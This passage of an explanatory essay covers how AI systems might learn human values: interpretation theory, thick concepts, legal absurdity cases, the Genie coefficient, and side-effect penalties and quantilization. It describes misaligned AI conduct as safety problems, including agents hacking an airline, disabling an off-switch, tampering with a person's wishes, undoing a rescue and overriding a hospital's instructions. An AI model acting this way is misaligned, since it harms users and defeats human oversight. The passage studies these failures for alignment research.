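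Lewis thought that objective differences between natural and unnatural properties partly explain this preference. If so, a machine might learn to dismiss the Monday desire without knowing anything about human values. But dying young is about as natural a property as living long, so naturalness would not help it rule out the reversed twin.

A bigger difficulty for the machine is that charity depends on the interpreter's own opinion of what people ought to desire. Lewis accepts this, since the alternative is to go by an opinion we don't hold. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three charitable interpreters with different desires would interpret the same person in three different ways. A paperclip maximiser, applying charity by its own standards, might conclude that the woman stepped back to save a pair of hands that could make paperclips.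 To use charity safely, it would need to apply human standards instead.

Lewis could reply that his principles belong to the common-sense theory that defines "desire", so someone who thinks that people systematically avoid what they desire hasn't grasped what desire is. He even wrote that if two different interpretations were proved to fit all the constraints perfectly, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. This is a good reason not to take the anti-rational reading seriously, but the machine would still first have to acquire the human concept of desire, including some view of what it is reasonable for a person to want. Even if a machine with a different concept reasoned flawlessly, it would be working out something other than what people desire.

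Assuming that people are perfectly rational wouldn't be enough either. Under the decision theory that Lewis and Davidson both relied on, a preference depends on probability multiplied by desirability. An outcome with a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 4 therefore counts the same as one with a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of 8. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that someone could have preferences that fully satisfy this theory but do not determine which of two things she thinks more likely. Other theories avoid the problem, but they either demand more consistency than real people have or use information that an interpreter couldn't get from physical facts.

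Some philosophers deny that we need charity. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, prefers to start with what a person perceives and then assign beliefs and meanings. That might establish that the woman sees the press coming down, but not whether she minds.

### How much a machine has to assume

The assumption can be weak, but it has to be of the right kind. Suppose a machine starts by assigning equal probability to the woman wanting to live and wanting to die, and assumes that people choose what they want only 51% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. A single step back from a press is very weak evidence that she wants to live. After a hundred such choices, the odds that she does are (51/49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55 to 1.

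Now suppose another machine assigns a 51% probability to her always being rational and a 49% probability to her always being anti-rational. After a hundred choices, or a million, it still assigns only a 51% probability to her wanting to live. Both machines have the same confidence that any single choice reflects what she wants. The first learns quickly because it assumes that her mistakes are random, while the second allows for the possibility that she chooses wrongly every time.

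Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied how much an observer can learn from people who are still finding out what is good for them. In one version, they assume only that the person's average shortfall from her best option shrinks towards zero over time, which excludes an anti-rational person, who never improves. They prove that the observer can then learn which action is best for her by assuming that it is whatever she did last. But the observer can't reliably learn how much better that action is than the others.

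A stronger assumption makes this possible. Suppose she chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so that she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If she picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, tea scores about 1 point more. If she steps back from the press 99.9% of the time, living scores about 7 points more than dying. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if people come to choose in roughly this way, an observer can recover the scores with an average error that shrinks over time. Under the weaker assumption, a machine could infer that it should keep her away from presses, but not how to weigh her life against other things people want.

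Assumptions like these work well when they are close to the truth. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how drivers trade off things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It was safe to assume that drivers want to reach their destinations, and the project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

A machine can predict people well and still serve them badly if its assumptions are wrong. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a service that recommends one video a day to each of 150 users, who had tastes but also weaknesses for tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that had information about both got users to finish about 77% of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. Their average score was −2.4, where 0 meant no gain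 or loss. When a system instead chose what each user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% of the videos, but their average score was about +3. A machine that treated watching a video as proof of wanting it would rate the first system higher.

### Learning from what people write

Today's language models learn by predicting text, and people constantly write about what other people want and why they act, so the models don't have to infer human wants from behaviour alone. For example, someone might write of a worker at a press, "She jumped back because she didn't want to lose a hand." That sentence contains both the behaviour and a person's explanation of it. Hardly anyone writes that she jumped back because she wanted to be crushed and always does the opposite of what she wants, so a model that predicts text well will give that explanation a very low probability.

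Gorman and Armstrong argued that a machine can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, and that normative assumptions work like labels on some of the data. One example is the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. They thought a full list of these assumptions would be too complex to write by hand. Human text contains a huge number of such labels, which people wrote for each other.

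This avoids the theorem without refuting it. Writing is behaviour, so every book is compatible with authors who want the opposite of what they say. But a language model doesn't have to rule that out to predict that people will say they don't want to become paperclips. The theorem applies only when someone infers from "people say they don't want this" that people don't want it. That inference needs a normative assumption, though it can be a short one, such as that people's common judgements about each other's wants are mostly right. Developers rely on something like this assumption whenever they treat a model's answers as information about people.

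A designer might try to avoid even that by giving the machine a rule to do nothing that people would object to. The machine would then have to predict only objections, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that predicts perfectly. But this rule has the same problem with tampering as the rule about waiting for the programmers' approval. Suppose the machine operated on the factory owner until she begged to become paperclips. Armstrong and Mindermann show that her behaviour would fit both a real wish that appeared after the operation and an unchanged wish that the machine had overridden. Almost everyone would choose the second explanation, and a model trained on human writing could predict that judgement, but the designer would have to write the rule so that the machine uses it.

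Other researchers combine text with explicit inference. To infer someone's motive, an observer has to consider what else she could have done, and tests of such inference usually give the program a list of alternatives. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model generates them instead. In one system tested in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a language model chooses a kitchen robot's next action based on the person's stated preferences and the model's general knowledge of cooking. In both cases, human writing supplies background that researchers would otherwise have to provide.

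People may learn many of their own background assumptions in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that humans must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation, since they often agree about what other people want. But according to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people learn even the norms of rationality from the society around them. These views can be reconciled, because a child who hears "He's crying because he wants his mother" is given an explanation of the behaviour but still has to trust the adult who gives it. A language model doesn't need that trust, because its training rewards it for reproducing the explanation whether or not it's true.

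A model that learns in this way also learns people's mistakes and disagreements. Writers agree almost unanimously that nobody wants to become a paperclip. They agree much less about whether a man who works every weekend wants the money or can't face going home, and a model that has read everything written about such men will have learned both explanations.

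## Applying "absurd" and "harmful" to new cases

People have written about the paperclip plan so often that a language model could condemn it just by repeating them. But a capable machine will also come up with plans that nobody has written about, and it will have to judge whether words like "absurd" and "harmful" apply to them. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether anyone can apply such words to new cases without sharing the outlook of the people who use them. Judges have had to make similar decisions about new cases for centuries, and they recorded their reasons.

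### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call an evaluative concept "thick" if it also describes the thing it evaluates, and "thin" if it does little more than evaluate. If a friend tells you that Mark's wedding speech was tactless, you can start to guess what he said, but if she only calls it bad, you learn little more than that she disapproves. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Väyrynen 2016) gives "kind", "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel" as further examples of thick concepts. "Harmful" is fairly thick, since it suggests injury or loss. "Absurd" is thinner, because it means little more than that something offends against good sense.

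In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams described thick concepts, such as cruelty, as both "action-guiding" and "world-guided". If a plan is cruel, people usually have a reason not to carry it out. But they can be wrong about whether it is cruel, and those who have learned the word tend to agree about new cases. A machine that only has to predict their verdicts needs to track the features of the world they respond to, but those features don't have to motivate the machine.

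According to Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, the philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a word like "tactful" combines a neutral description with approval of whatever fits it. On this theory, a learner could ignore the approval, learn the description, and correctly sort every future action as tactful or not.

John McDowell doubted that any T had to exist. He accepted that two actions can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, but it doesn't follow that all cruel actions share something you could describe without using the idea of cruelty. Väyrynen quotes examples from other philosophers in *Shapelessness in Context*. Margaret Little points out that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt, or leave a person off the guest list for a party, while causing pain with a spinal tap need not be cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines a child who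 desperately wants chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, or it might be kind because her teeth could rot. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder.

Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if its instances have no such neutral pattern. Tact seems to be shapeless too. As Roberts observes, you can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed or by staying and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it is tactful if it stops the other person from making an embarrassing mistake.

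Suppose a machine has studied a thousand cruel acts, all of them blows, insults or exclusions. Then, during an argument, a man deletes the only recording his sister has of their dead mother's voice. Physically, this is the same as deleting any other file. Anyone who understands why people object to cruelty would immediately recognise this as cruel, but a machine that had learned only the outward features of its examples would probably miss it.

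Hare's critics often say that an outsider couldn't learn to use such words correctly, and Roberts shows that this could mean two things. It could mean that there is a neutral pattern, but one so complicated that an outsider would be very unlikely to spot it. In that case, a machine that compared millions of examples might find it. Or it could mean that there is no neutral pattern, in which case more computing power wouldn't help.

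### Understanding a value without adopting it

Williams agreed with much of McDowell's argument but made an exception that matters for machines. An insightful observer, such as an anthropologist living in another society, can learn to anticipate how people there will use a thick concept without sharing their values. But the observer can't ignore those values, because to predict the next case he has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of the concept, which means understanding why its users care about the distinction.

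Williams compares this with school slang. Suppose the pupils at a school call one of its buildings "Weeds", and everyone accepts that only they may use the name. A visitor can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but when a pupil says it, the visitor can tell whether it is true. Thick concepts are harder because an outsider has no neutral word of his own for the same thing. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, note that Williams later called this position the "ethnographic stance", which means understanding a way of thinking from the inside while knowing that there are others.

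The observer has an accurate model of the society's values without holding them, like the antiques dealer who knew which letters the family would miss. So even if McDowell is right that cruel acts share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms, a machine wouldn't have to care about cruelty to recognise it. It would need a model that included both why people mind cruelty and which acts they have minded so far.

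An example in Tsu (2012), *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, shows how knowing the reason for an act can help someone apply a concept to new cases. A man who is no longer young puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, and a Chinese onlooker regards this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why they were pious. But if someone explained that the man was trying to cheer his parents up, the foreigner might recognise the next pious act even if it involved no dancing.

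Language models are trained on many explanations like this. McDowell's outsider has only neutral descriptions of actions and a record of which ones people called cruel. A language model's training data also includes people's arguments about whether something was cruel, their apologies, and their complaints that someone has missed the point. That makes the model more like the anthropologist. Whether it grasps anything *imaginatively* is still an open question, but for prediction, what matters is how often it gets new cases right.

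### Whether finite learners must have found a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. As Tsu reports their argument, people have finite minds and learn a word like "game" from a limited number of examples, yet they can then tell whether a new activity is a game. They must have picked up something the examples share, even if they can't put it into words, because otherwise their success with new cases would be a mystery.

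The shared feature can be a list of alternatives. Suppose chess and draughts share feature F1, draughts and bowls share F2, and bowls and tennis share F3. No single feature is common to all four games, but each has F1, F2 or F3.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that moral words apply to actions because of the actions' other properties. In one of their examples, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge that the action was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and change back when we learn that it also led to many more deaths. Since our judgement responds to each new fact, they find it incredible that the actions we call right have nothing in common except that we call them right.

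If they are correct, an outsider with enough data could in principle find the pattern without sharing anyone's values. But a pattern that fits the old cases may not fit a new one. If a fifth activity has only feature F4, the list "F1 or F2 or F3" excludes it, though people might still call it a game. To classify it as people do, the learner needs a tendency to see F4 as the same sort of thing as the other three. Yudkowsky raised this problem about labelled pictures of smiles. People may agree about the fifth activity because they all enjoy playing, and a machine that doesn't share that enjoyment would need a built-in assumption or a model of what people enjoy.

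Tsu gives several other explanations of how people apply words to new cases. In one, from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people compare new things with typical examples. They take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which is hard to explain if they are checking both for the same feature. In another, people learn rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and withdraw the conclusion that a particular bird flies when they find out it is a penguin. McDowell's own explanation, borrowed from Stanley Cavell, is that people share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous.

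If people judge by typical examples, the paperclip plan is an easy case. The method is new, but killing everyone is clearly a typical harm. A harder case would be a machine that secretly edited the messages friends sent each other so that everyone seemed slightly more agreeable. That resembles fraud in some ways and good manners in others, so people might disagree about it.

Tsu also reports the objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and nobody has produced such a pattern for "game". This objection is weaker for machines, because a neural network can store a pattern in billions of numbers that no one could write out as a definition.

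Väyrynen doubts that evaluative words are special. "Horse" and "red" are also notoriously difficult to define in other terms, and perhaps no one can say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. If he is right, the lack of a neutral definition is no particular obstacle to learning the word "cruel", because machines already recognise horses in photographs without a definition of a horse.

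Even so, the skill may not extend to every new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes an argument that a wise person could reliably judge the full range of new situations only if a finite number of considerations mattered and they interacted in regular ways. Some critics reply that even wise people can misjudge utterly novel circumstances. A very powerful machine could create such circumstances, and an accurate model of human judgement would then make the same mistakes people do.

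### Absurd results in court

Judges regularly have to decide whether a general rule covers a case its drafters never considered. In the 1860s, a Kentucky sheriff named Kirby boarded a steamboat with a warrant and arrested a man for murder. The man was carrying the mail at the time, so prosecutors charged Kirby under a federal law against knowingly and wilfully obstructing the mail. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court decided he had committed no crime. It held that judges should limit general words so that they don't lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence", and should presume that the legislature intended such exceptions.

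The court cited two much older examples. A law in Bologna punished anyone who drew blood in the streets with the utmost severity, but judges held that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit. An English statute made it a felony to break out of prison, but a prisoner who escaped from a burning jail was "not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt".

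American lawyers call this the absurdity doctrine, which allows a judge to depart from the plain words of a law when following them would produce an absurd result. The surgeon drew blood in the street, so the words of the Bologna law applied to him. To see that he should go free, a judge had to know that the law was meant to stop violence, that people value the work of surgeons, and that opening a vein was a treatment. Doctors no longer bleed people who have fits, and someone who did it today might well be taken to court. The old verdict therefore depended on a medical belief that doctors have since abandoned, as well as on values that have hardly changed.

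*Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892) was more controversial. Congress had banned bringing foreigners into the country under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a church in New York had hired a minister from England. The law exempted actors, lecturers and singers, among others, but not ministers. The Supreme Court admitted that the hiring fell within the letter of the law but still ruled for the church. It had some evidence that Congress was worried about cheap manual labour, but it also argued at length that Americans were a religious people, and called the United States "a Christian nation". A judge with no special regard for religion could have found nothing absurd about applying the law to a minister.

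In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about when applying a rule requires looking beyond the settled meaning of its words. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He thought the rule plainly covers an ordinary car, and that judges have to look further only for doubtful cases like roller skates and toy cars. Fuller asked what would happen if some local patriots wanted to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial.

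Fuller's other example was a rule against sleeping in railway stations. At three in the morning, a passenger whose train is late nods off sitting upright on a bench. Nearby, a man has settled down for the night with a blanket and a pillow, but the police arrive before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, but it was presumably meant for people like the man with the blanket. To see this, you have to know why a town would want such a rule, not just who was asleep.

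The legal scholar John Manning criticised the whole practice in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003). Legislators bargain with each other, and one side may have demanded an odd-looking clause in exchange for its votes. A judge who corrects the oddity may undo the deal. Statutes also do not list absurd results, so judges have to rely on social values that nobody enacted, and they can easily mistake their own values for everyone's. Manning preferred to interpret the words as a reasonable reader would understand them in context, and thought this would resolve many of the famous examples.

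His criticism applies to machines as well. Suppose a hospital wants to keep one operating theatre free for emergencies, so it tells a scheduling program to leave the theatre empty every afternoon. The program works out that this delays hundreds of operations a year, decides that nobody could have wanted this, and fills the theatre. A machine that overrides its instructions whenever a result looks absurd will override some that were given for good reasons, although never overriding them risks carrying out a disastrous one.

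The cases suggest that people agree that a result is absurd when it would appall nearly everyone, as with the surgeon and the burning jail, and agree less when it offends only some of them. The sample is biased, since lawyers remember the surgeon's case because it is so clear, and the judges in these cases had similar backgrounds. Still, turning everyone into paperclips resembles the surgeon's case much more than the minister's.

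### Measuring what a reasonable person would have understood

Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done or understood. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), propose judging AI agents the same way. A friend you send for coffee won't come back with unroasted beans or a cup she grabbed from someone's hand. An agent might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. The Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what people ask an agent for and what it does. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

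The proposal distinguishes two kinds of genie behaviour. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his wish, misreads the request, as when an agent asked to stop spam calls changes your phone number. A "golem" genie does what you wanted but causes harm in the process, as when an agent hacks the airline to book your flight. Schneier and Raghavan call the paperclip maximiser the ultimate golem genie. An ordinary mistake, such as sending you last quarter's figures, doesn't count as genie behaviour.

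Schneier and Raghavan propose testing agents on tasks that contain a tempting shortcut, which would satisfy the words of the request but which a reasonable person would reject. Researchers could also make the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. The score would reflect an agent's worst behaviour, weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and penalise agents that refuse everything or ask endless questions. Schneier and Raghavan haven't yet given a formula or tested any agents.

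The weights would matter a great deal. Suppose two agents each attempt a hundred tasks. Agent A sends a shop a fake legal threat over a faulty toaster and does something equally bad on nine other tasks. Agent B behaves perfectly except that it breaks into an airline's computers once. If every failure counts equally, B scores ten times better than A. If the judges give each of A's failures a weight of 1 and the break-in a weight of 50, B scores five times worse. If they give the break-in a weight of only 5, B scores twice as well as A. The agents behave the same way in each case, so their ranking depends on how serious the judges think the break-in is.

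Schneier and Raghavan accept that the test requires human judgement. They also observe that people misunderstand each other more often when they differ in age, culture and background, which raises the question of who should judge. English lawyers used to picture the reasonable person as a south London man, "the man on the Clapham omnibus", and one reader of the proposal joked that it was time to bring him back. A panel of software engineers in California would probably have its own ideas about what is reasonable, for example about whether an agent may read a colleague's calendar to arrange a meeting.

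A reasonable person can also be wrong about what a particular user wants. Suppose a widow tells an agent to delete her old newsletters, and one of them is a gardening bulletin that her husband used to write. A reasonable stranger would delete it with the rest. An agent that did the same would pass the test, even though she would have very much wanted to keep the bulletin.

Another reader objected that an AI system can behave in practically endless ways, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. This is true, and it raises the problem of finite learners again, because a good test score is reassuring only if the agent handles untested cases similarly.

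### Extending values without an answer key

Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want, argued in 2026 that values are harder to extend to new cases than factual beliefs. If an AI has a false belief about how steel bends, it can bend some steel to check. It can also drop a concept that has stopped being useful. A sufficiently powerful system might predict the world atom by atom and never need the concept of a human being. Armstrong thinks values have no such ground truth, so no experiment can show that a machine has extended the word "harm" correctly. We also wouldn't want it to drop humans from its values because the concept of a human was no longer useful for making predictions.

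He concludes that AI systems will extend human values badly by default, and he wants to build systems that extend them explicitly, in roughly the way people do. He also hopes to sell these systems, so he has an interest in persuading people that other methods won't work.

Armstrong seems right that a machine can't derive what counts as harm from physics. But people's reactions provide a partial check, at least when they can look at a case and talk it over. Courts rely on this check, and so would the Genie coefficient. The check is weakest for cases that nobody has considered, because people may not have an opinion until asked, and their answer may depend on the description they're given.

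Armstrong thinks that people facing an unfamiliar situation notice that it doesn't fit, work out which of its features matter, and then weigh those features to reach a verdict. He worries that language models, though good at the weighing, tend to accept whatever features the description gives them. You can describe a loving relationship so that it sounds like slavery, and someone who weighs only the details you give will reach the wrong verdict.

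Armstrong illustrated this with an informal test. According to an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one isn't really human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked Claude who was correct.

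Claude sided with the second listener, explaining that being small, pale or slow doesn't stop anyone from being human. It recognised the story of Plato and Diogenes and said the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird, but it did not raise the possibility that the small, pale fellow might be the plucked bird.

Claude's answer is very weak evidence. Armstrong reported one answer to one prompt, and didn't say how people would have done on the same question. Many people would surely have answered as Claude did, since "one of his fellows" normally means another person, and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading. By Grice's reasoning, a cooperative speaker talking about a chicken would have said so. A better test would use many disguised descriptions and straightforward versions of the same scenes, and compare the models' answers with those of people who read the same text.

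In the online discussion that followed, one reader argued instead that Claude's mistake came from missing evidence, and that a model with a camera might not have made it. Anyone standing in front of Diogenes could see a chicken, while Claude had only a few words to go on. The reader estimated that the phrase "a featherless biped" carries about 83 bits of information, far less than a glance at the bird.

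Armstrong agreed that engineers could solve this problem by training a system to describe scenes, but he expected that system to fail somewhere else. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which he said still need human oversight because they can't handle new situations consistently. That is too pessimistic about the cars, since driverless taxis already carry passengers on public roads, though they still get into trouble in unusual conditions. Armstrong conceded that people who expect steady improvement and people who see an endless series of patches can both cite the same evidence.

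Another reader thought people exaggerate how much worse language models are than humans at handling new situations. The reader also warned that getting better at new *tasks* wouldn't automatically make a system better at extending values, and Armstrong strongly agreed with this warning. A machine could become very good at designing new kinds of factories without getting better at judging whether people would want to live near them.

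The hardest question in the discussion was how to check whether such an AI had achieved its moral goals. Armstrong answered that with a good theory of generalisation, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. But researchers would have to agree on the right answers before they could grade such a test. For example, they would need to agree on whether removing people's capacity for grief, at their own request, would harm them.

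## Warning signs that use no model of values

A designer who can't settle what counts as harm could instead build a machine that avoids large or irreversible changes of any kind, strange plans, or anything unfamiliar. Turning everyone into paperclips would be large, irreversible, strange and unfamiliar, so a rule against any of these should catch it. Researchers developed the best-known rules of this kind between 2015 and 2019 and tested them mostly in small simulations and simple games.

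### A vase in the way

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a robot that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible. A vase stands on the shortest route, and since nobody mentioned it, the robot walks into it. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, because that means breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

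total = reward − λ × *d*

Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily that counts. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*₀(*x*) − *R*(*x*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states. *R*₀(*x*) is how easily the robot could reach state *x* from the baseline, and *R*(*x*) is how easily it can reach *x* now. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the robot can reach *x* and 0 if it can't. Because of the "max", the penalty grows when the robot closes off states but doesn't shrink when it opens up new ones.

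Suppose the robot is at A or B and the vase is intact or broken, so there are only four states. A robot that does nothing could still reach all four, as could one that has walked round the vase, so the detour has a penalty of 0. A robot that has smashed the vase can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so *d* is ½.

If the short route earns a reward of 10 and the detour earns 9, a robot that considers only reward will take the short route and smash the vase. With a penalty of ½ for smashing it and a penalty weight λ of 4, the short route scores only 10 − 4 × ½ = 8, so the robot takes the detour even though nobody has told it that people like vases. It would still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50, because the reward would outweigh the penalty.

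### From the vase to the planet

The same formula applies to a paperclip plan. Suppose the description of the world records whether each of ten towns is inhabited, and every combination is possible at the start. Once the machine has turned everyone into paperclips, all ten entries stay "no" permanently. Only one in 1,024 of the original states is still reachable, so *d* is about 0.999, close to the maximum of 1.

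Suppose the description also covers ten diseases, and a machine permanently eradicates them all. This closes off every state in which any of them exists, so *d* is again about 0.999. Eradicating only one disease gives a *d* of ½, the same as breaking the only vase in the room. The formula measures how much the machine has irreversibly changed, so eradicating diseases can score as high as a massacre.

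Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, which are extra goals that the machine doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. They call the method attainable utility preservation. For an action *a*, the penalty is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the machine could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, and *Q*ᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do so after waiting instead. They usually divide the result by the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(nothing) values, so that the units don't matter, and then multiply it by λ.

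This penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to build bridges, grow wheat and deliver letters, and a machine that waits would score 10 on each. To use up the planet, it must first seize the factories and power stations, which might raise the first two scores to 40 each. The penalty for this is (30 + 30 + 0)/30 = 2, whereas a measure that counted only losses would give 0.

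But curing a common disease could also make the machine more capable, because more people would be healthy enough to help it. If the scores rose to 13, 14 and 12, the formula would penalize the cure by 0.3, though this is less than the penalty for seizing the factories.

### The choices inside the formula

The designer has to decide what the description of the world includes. If it covers only steel, wire and stock levels, killing everyone makes no states unreachable and incurs no penalty. If it includes the position of every grain of sand, ordinary digging makes an enormous number of states unreachable.

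These measures also depend on the baseline, the state of the world against which the robot's effects are compared. Krakovna and colleagues tested a robot in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the state of the world at the start, two of the three measures led the robot to take the dish off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. Using what would have happened without the robot as the baseline avoids this. But under that baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since it would have broken anyway without the robot. By the same logic, a machine rewarded for curing a patient might afterwards let her die.

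Both research teams prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to undo a rescue. But doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the spill adds no damage compared with a crash.

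Choosing how much weight to give each state is also a value judgment. Relative reachability weights every state equally, although people care far more about keeping some states available than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning unequal weights from human feedback, which would give the machine a partial model of values.

Finally, the designer has to set λ. With λ at 1 instead of 4, the robot in the four-state example smashes the vase because doing so earns 9.5. The problem is much worse in the paperclip case. If each paperclip earns 1 point and the plan makes 10²⁷ of them, a penalty that can never exceed λ stops the plan only if λ is around 10²⁷ or more. Then closing off even a trillionth of the possible states incurs a penalty of 10¹⁵ points, so a machine that could make a million paperclips in an ordinary factory would probably not start. The designer could cap the reward for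 paperclips instead, but then she has to decide how many paperclips are enough.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300. For each penalty and each test, they kept the value that did best on a score that represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the robot. Those preferences therefore determined how strongly each penalty applied, even though they aren't part of its formula.

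### Ruling out catastrophes with a rough measure

Turner and colleagues have a good answer to much of this. They don't claim that their penalty tracks what people value. They argue that an action that ruins the prospects for one goal usually affects many others, so a machine that can still pursue a varied set of goals can probably still pursue the right one, "even without knowing anything about it". The designers can then notice their mistake and correct the machine.

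They tested this in five small gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Each of the 30 auxiliary goals assigned random scores to states of the grid. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent with the penalty avoided all three and two other kinds of bad behaviour. A simpler version failed the off-switch test, but as few as five random goals were enough in the other gridworlds.

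They also suggest a way to set λ without knowing the right value in advance. The designer starts with a high value, at which the agent does very little, and lowers it until the agent becomes useful. In these tests the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1. This procedure limits the harm from early mistakes, but somebody has to watch what the agent does and judge when to stop lowering λ.

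A designer might also accept the false alarm about the cure. People can review a plan to eradicate a disease and approve it, and the delay does much less damage than mistakenly letting a system use up the planet. That comparison relies on human values, but the designer can make it once and build it in, much as the clearance firm wrote one rule about photographs. A crude measure could then protect people even if the system has no model of what they value.

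The tests only partly support this, because a gridworld state is already a short list of things that a person thought worth including, such as crates, vases and people. Random goals defined over those things have a fair chance of involving something that matters, whereas random goals about the positions of atoms might mostly involve things nobody would notice. Turner and colleagues expected that a small set of "somewhat task-relevant" goals would work in more realistic settings, but a person has to choose those goals.

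*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of this penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, which can include smaller language models. If those evaluators have learned from human writing, the penalty does use a model of values.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's proposal, called quantilization, limits how hard a machine searches for the best plan. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the machine starts with a base distribution of actions, for example weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks them by its own goal and picks at random from the top few per cent. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a* and the machine picks from the top fraction *q*, then it chooses *a* with a probability of at most

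*D*(*a*)/*q*

Suppose one in a billion of the plans that human factory managers come up with would kill everyone. A machine that always takes the plan that makes the most paperclips might choose a lethal plan every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of plans has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing one. Over a million separate choices, though, the risk could be almost 10%, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they have to act repeatedly.

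The protection comes from the managers, whose plans are mostly harmless because they care about other people or at least want to avoid prison. The machine's plans are therefore mostly harmless too, even though it doesn't know why the managers avoid harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and then asks where such a trusted heap comes from.

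Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, stated the assumption precisely. The human demonstrations must reflect whatever the designer left out of the goal, so that the average loss from those omissions in the demonstrations is at most *k*. A quantilizer then loses at most *k*/*q*, provided that the things left out can only make the outcome worse. If *k* is 2 points and *q* is 1%, the upper bound on the loss is 200 points.

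Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the real aim in all three tasks, but imitating the human players did somewhat better still in two of them. In the third, the hopping task, a quantilizer using the top 1% clearly beat imitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the safety benefits of quantilizers are unlikely to outweigh their drawbacks, because they restrict planning everywhere, including where it would be harmless. A cure that no human researcher would think of is as improbable in the base distribution as a bizarre disaster, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose either.

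### Caution about the unfamiliar

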